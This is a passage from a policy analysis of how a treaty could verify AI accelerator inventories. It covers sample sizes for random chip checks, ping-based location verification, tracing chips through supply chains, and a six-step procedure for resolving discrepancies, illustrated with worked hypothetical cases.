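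Inspectors also have to look for rooms that the floor plan omits. The CFE Treaty let hosts close off rooms whose doors were too narrow for a tank, and a similar rule for data centers could be based on power. A full rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, so a room without heavy cabling cannot run one, though it could store the chips. Electricity meters offer a rougher check. At one kilowatt each, 42,800 accelerators draw about 43 megawatts. If the halls use 60 megawatts, inspectors can ask what is drawing the rest.

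### How many chips to check

If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, a random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* checks find their chips with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of discovering at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For this to reach 95 percent, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*):

| Share missing | Missing chips at Ashford | Checks needed |
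|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2,140 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 428 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 43 | 2,995 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check a random sample of roughly three divided by the share of chips missing. The size of the site hardly matters, so at a large campus they need to check only a small fraction of the inventory. But even if only 1 percent of a large campus's chips are missing, that is a lot of chips.

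The formula assumes that the list is fixed before the draw, that every chip is equally likely to be drawn, and that inspectors always recognize a gap. The last assumption is the least reliable. If the operator has put forged labels on substitute chips and inspectors notice only half of them, finding a 1 percent gap takes 598 checks instead of 299. The formula also assumes an endless list, so it overstates the number of checks needed at small sites. If five chips are missing from a list of 500, 225 checks are enough.

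Inspectors could save time by checking whole racks, but they could easily miss racks that the state has emptied. Ashford has about 594 racks of 72 chips each, and a random draw of 299 chips would send the team to around 235 of them. Opening five racks would let the team check up to 360 chips, but if the state had emptied six racks, about 1 percent of the total, a team that opened five at random would have only a 5 percent chance of finding an empty one.

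If checking a chip takes ten minutes, which is a guess, nine inspectors could complete 299 checks in about five and a half hours. They would need more than a working week for 2,995 checks, and the operator would have to take many more servers out of service. A routine visit could reasonably aim to detect a gap of 1 percent, with the larger sample reserved for sites where questions have already come up.

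### The cost of inspections

Baker's rough calculations in 2023 put both the direct financial cost of inspecting AI chips and the direct interruptions to data centers below or close to what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. Baker considers only rules on AI development that needs a great deal of computation, and assumes that developers cannot get around those rules with ordinary commercial chips.

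Baker was considering AI development on thousands of specialized chips. By 2026 companies had produced more than 20 million.

This growth does not increase the checks needed to detect a given share of missing chips at one site, but it does if governments want to detect a fixed number. Ten thousand hidden chips are 1 percent of a million, which takes 299 checks across the whole list to detect, but only 0.05 percent of 20 million, which takes about 6,000. The number of sites also matters, because inspecting each one takes a team, a flight and a day of escorts. Baker's comparison may well still hold for a treaty that covers the few hundred largest data centers, but it is hard to believe for one that covers every cluster of 16 chips.

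### Remote location checks

A cheaper method is to have the chips report their location. *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), a CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen written with export controls in mind, compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that he and his co-authors assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, the ping check, met all four criteria.

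In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the timing limits how far away the chip can be, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. If a server in Singapore gets its reply after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

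AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that fewer than 500 servers sending pings to chips could give good location accuracy worldwide, after an update to the chips' firmware. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. CSET still recommends combining a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

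The method is too coarse to check an inventory hall by hall. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles and says this is enough to identify a chip's country with near-perfect accuracy. That may be true in most places, but it is doubtful at two of the borders where American officials most want to know which side a chip is on. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is about a kilometer from Singapore, and Shenzhen borders Hong Kong.

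A ping check also doesn't show who is using a chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the same bill, says this protects privacy, since the software would not reveal what models a chip is training or what data it is processing. This is an advantage for an inventory of holdings, but it leaves a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use another machine to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognizing each chip by features of its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. A national inventory would be a much harder test, because even one false match in 10,000 would produce 500 errors among five million chips.

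Some location reporting has already begun. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for showing US export officials each chip's identity and location. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about half a percent of the world total. It depends on signed self-reports, which, according to Voltgrid News, work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

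In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026).

A treaty would add problems that export officials do not have. China would be reluctant to let American firmware report on its data centers, and military sites may not be connected to any outside network. Chips that are broken or in storage cannot respond. A missing response is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it would help inspectors decide where to look. They could check more of the chips that had not responded, along with a random sample of those that had.

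### Data centers that nobody has listed

These checks do not find a building that is missing from the list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Other sources also provide less information about smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention, and many more ordinary buildings could house them.

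They conclude that tracking new chips would be much more reliable than searching for hidden ones. Officials would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. A missing chip would leave a gap in the records wherever it ended up. Very few companies would have to cooperate. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

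If every new chip were tracked this way, governments would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. That first search would still be hard because so many chips are already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave aside law, commerce and sovereignty.

Production records show how many chips are missing, and perhaps who bought them, but locating the chips still requires satellites and informants.

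### Six steps for a discrepancy

The earlier treaties suggest a procedure for differences that inspectors, makers' records or satellites bring to light:

| Step | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Correction period | A state may correct a new list without admitting a violation | CFE allowed 90 days for the first lists |
| Explanation on site | The operator accounts for each difference before the inspectors leave | The commander's briefing under CFE |
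| Query in the commission | Another state submits the identifiers in question and gets an answer by a deadline | START's commission; its 15-day limit for questions about locations |
| Tolerance | A small remainder stays on record but does not count as a violation | The alarm threshold in the IAEA's material balance |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a place that is not on the list | CFE's searches of areas outside declared sites |
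| Political settlement | Governments agree how to count what they cannot resolve | The Soviet settlement of June 1991 |

States should benefit from candor, which Syria's late amendments lacked, so a correction should raise less suspicion if it arrives before inspectors announce a visit. States should have 90 days to correct their first list, but if they submit a new list every 90 days, they should have perhaps two weeks to correct each later one.

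The tolerance needs the most care. The IAEA's threshold allows for measurement error, but inspectors can count accelerators exactly, so a tolerance here would allow only for lost paperwork and chips in transit. A tolerance of 0.1 percent would let Ashford be 43 chips short.

A government could abuse a per-site limit on differences by keeping every site just inside it. If 200 sites were each 40 chips short, the government could hide 8,000 chips. Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions and partly cancel out. If each site's error has a standard deviation of 20 chips, the standard deviation of the total for 200 independent sites is 20 × √200, or about 283. A national shortfall of 8,000 is therefore too large to be an accident, even if every site is within its limit. The commission should add up the differences, including surpluses, and set a separate limit for the total.

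Challenge inspections would also need changes. A CFE team could search up to 65 square kilometers, an area that in a city would contain thousands of buildings, so an AI treaty would have to let inspectors name a specific building. The host could remove the chips before they arrived, but the transformers, pipes and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, and a room full of empty racks would need explaining. If the treaty keeps CFE's right of refusal, the commission should at least keep the question open after a refusal.

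### A site that is 150 chips short

Suppose Ashford's list for 1 October shows 42,800 accelerators. In mid-November, inspectors ask the operator for a full count, and the operator's management software detects 42,650. The shortfall is 150 accelerators, or 0.35 percent.

The inspectors first test the software's count with a random sample. If 150 chips are missing, inspectors making 299 checks should find about one missing, and they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If they found ten missing, the true shortfall would almost certainly be far larger than 150.

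They find one. The site's message for October had already reported 120 failed chips returned to the maker and eight replacements, so the inspectors were expecting 42,688. The operator explains the remaining 38 by saying that it has returned another 42 since then and received four. The figures now agree:

42,800 − 162 + 12 = 42,650.

The arithmetic is not proof, because the operator supplied most of the figures. The inspectors can check where the missing chips were installed. Failed chips should be scattered around the campus, so failure would be a poor explanation if 144 of the missing chips had filled two complete racks. The inspectors can also ask the maker's depot for the 162 identifiers. The depot's records are better evidence than the operator's because another company keeps them, preferably in another country.

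Suppose the depot has received 147 of 162 chips. State B sends the identifiers of the other 15 to the commission. State A traces 12 of them to a crate in a customs warehouse but cannot find the last three. Three is well within the tolerance, so the matter goes no further, but their identifiers remain on the list, marked as missing. If one of those chips later responds to a ping or turns up in another country's data center, State A will have to explain it.

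### A national gap of 200,000

In the second case, the discrepancy appears in records rather than during a visit. Makers' records show that 5.2 million accelerators have gone to buyers in State A, but A's list contains only five million. Checking A's declared sites would not explain the difference, since every listed chip may be where A says it is.

At this stage the gap is only a reason to ask questions. Even a large gap can have an innocent explanation. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Comparing sales to mainland buyers with a list of mainland data centers would have shown a gap three times as large as A's, even though nobody had hidden any chips.

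During the correction period, A works through its records with the makers. Its account, with invented figures, might be:

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Gap between makers' records and the list | 200,000 |
| Sold to buyers in A but still in warehouses abroad | −80,000 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | −40,000 |
| Resold abroad | −35,000 |
| In clusters too small to list | −15,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

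Other states can check most of this. The warehouses and the resold chips should appear on other countries' lists, and an inspector can sample the certificates. The entry for chips in small clusters is the weakest because A provides only a total.

There is no site where anyone could explain the remaining 30,000 chips, so they go straight to the commission. That number is six times what a 0.1 percent tolerance would allow. Suppose the makers' records, which give the identifiers and first buyers, show that 22,000 of the chips went to one reseller that has since closed. State B asks for a challenge inspection of the reseller's two warehouses and finds empty packaging. Satellites would probably find a single building holding all 30,000 chips, because it would need about 30 megawatts, but they might well miss 30 buildings using one megawatt each.

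A may be telling the truth when it says that the reseller smuggled the chips out. In that case another country has 22,000 more accelerators than the makers' records show. If that country is a party and its list is honest, the surplus there will match the shortage in A. If it is outside the agreement, or leaves the chips off its list, the declared lists won't show where the chips went.

The governments could then agree on how to count the disputed items without agreeing on the facts, roughly as the Soviet Union and its critics did in 1991. The 30,000 chips would count against A's limit until somebody found them, and A would have to keep 30,000 fewer elsewhere. This would give A a strong reason to watch its resellers. It would also be hard on a country in Malaysia's position, which would lose part of its allowance over chips it never controlled and may never have known about.

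### Companies, small items and absent makers

The officer who explained the missing tanks at a CFE garrison served the state that had declared them. At Ashford, the declaring state owns nothing. The site manager works for a cloud company, perhaps a foreign one, which would want to protect its customers and consult its lawyers. Each party would need a domestic law to make companies keep the records and admit foreign inspectors, and to penalize false entries. Baker thinks nuclear arms control has already faced this problem, since nuclear agreements also restrict companies and have to protect their secrets. But nuclear operators are licensed and their plants are easy to spot, whereas anyone with enough money can buy a server.

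START's treatment of misplaced missiles is another precedent that fits accelerators less well, because chips are small and numerous. A single accelerator in the wrong place may only show that someone bought a used server, but Baker's illustrative rules would treat it as START treated a missile in the wrong place. The commission would receive such cases constantly and would have to ignore most of them. It would have to look for violations in patterns of misplaced chips, and governments can argue for a long time about what a pattern shows.

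Settling a discrepancy in a national total depends most on chipmakers' records that the declaring state does not control. For an American declaration, the obvious records are Nvidia's, but China would then have to trust an American company. TSMC's records are more independent, but TSMC is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory and would not accept as a party to a treaty.

Huawei and its suppliers hold the records for Chinese-made chips. Nobody else would see them if China stayed outside the agreement, and if it joined, other governments would be checking a Chinese declaration against Chinese company files. Sales of high-bandwidth memory could provide an outside check as long as Chinese chipmakers bought it from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, but those companies' records would not include memory made in China.
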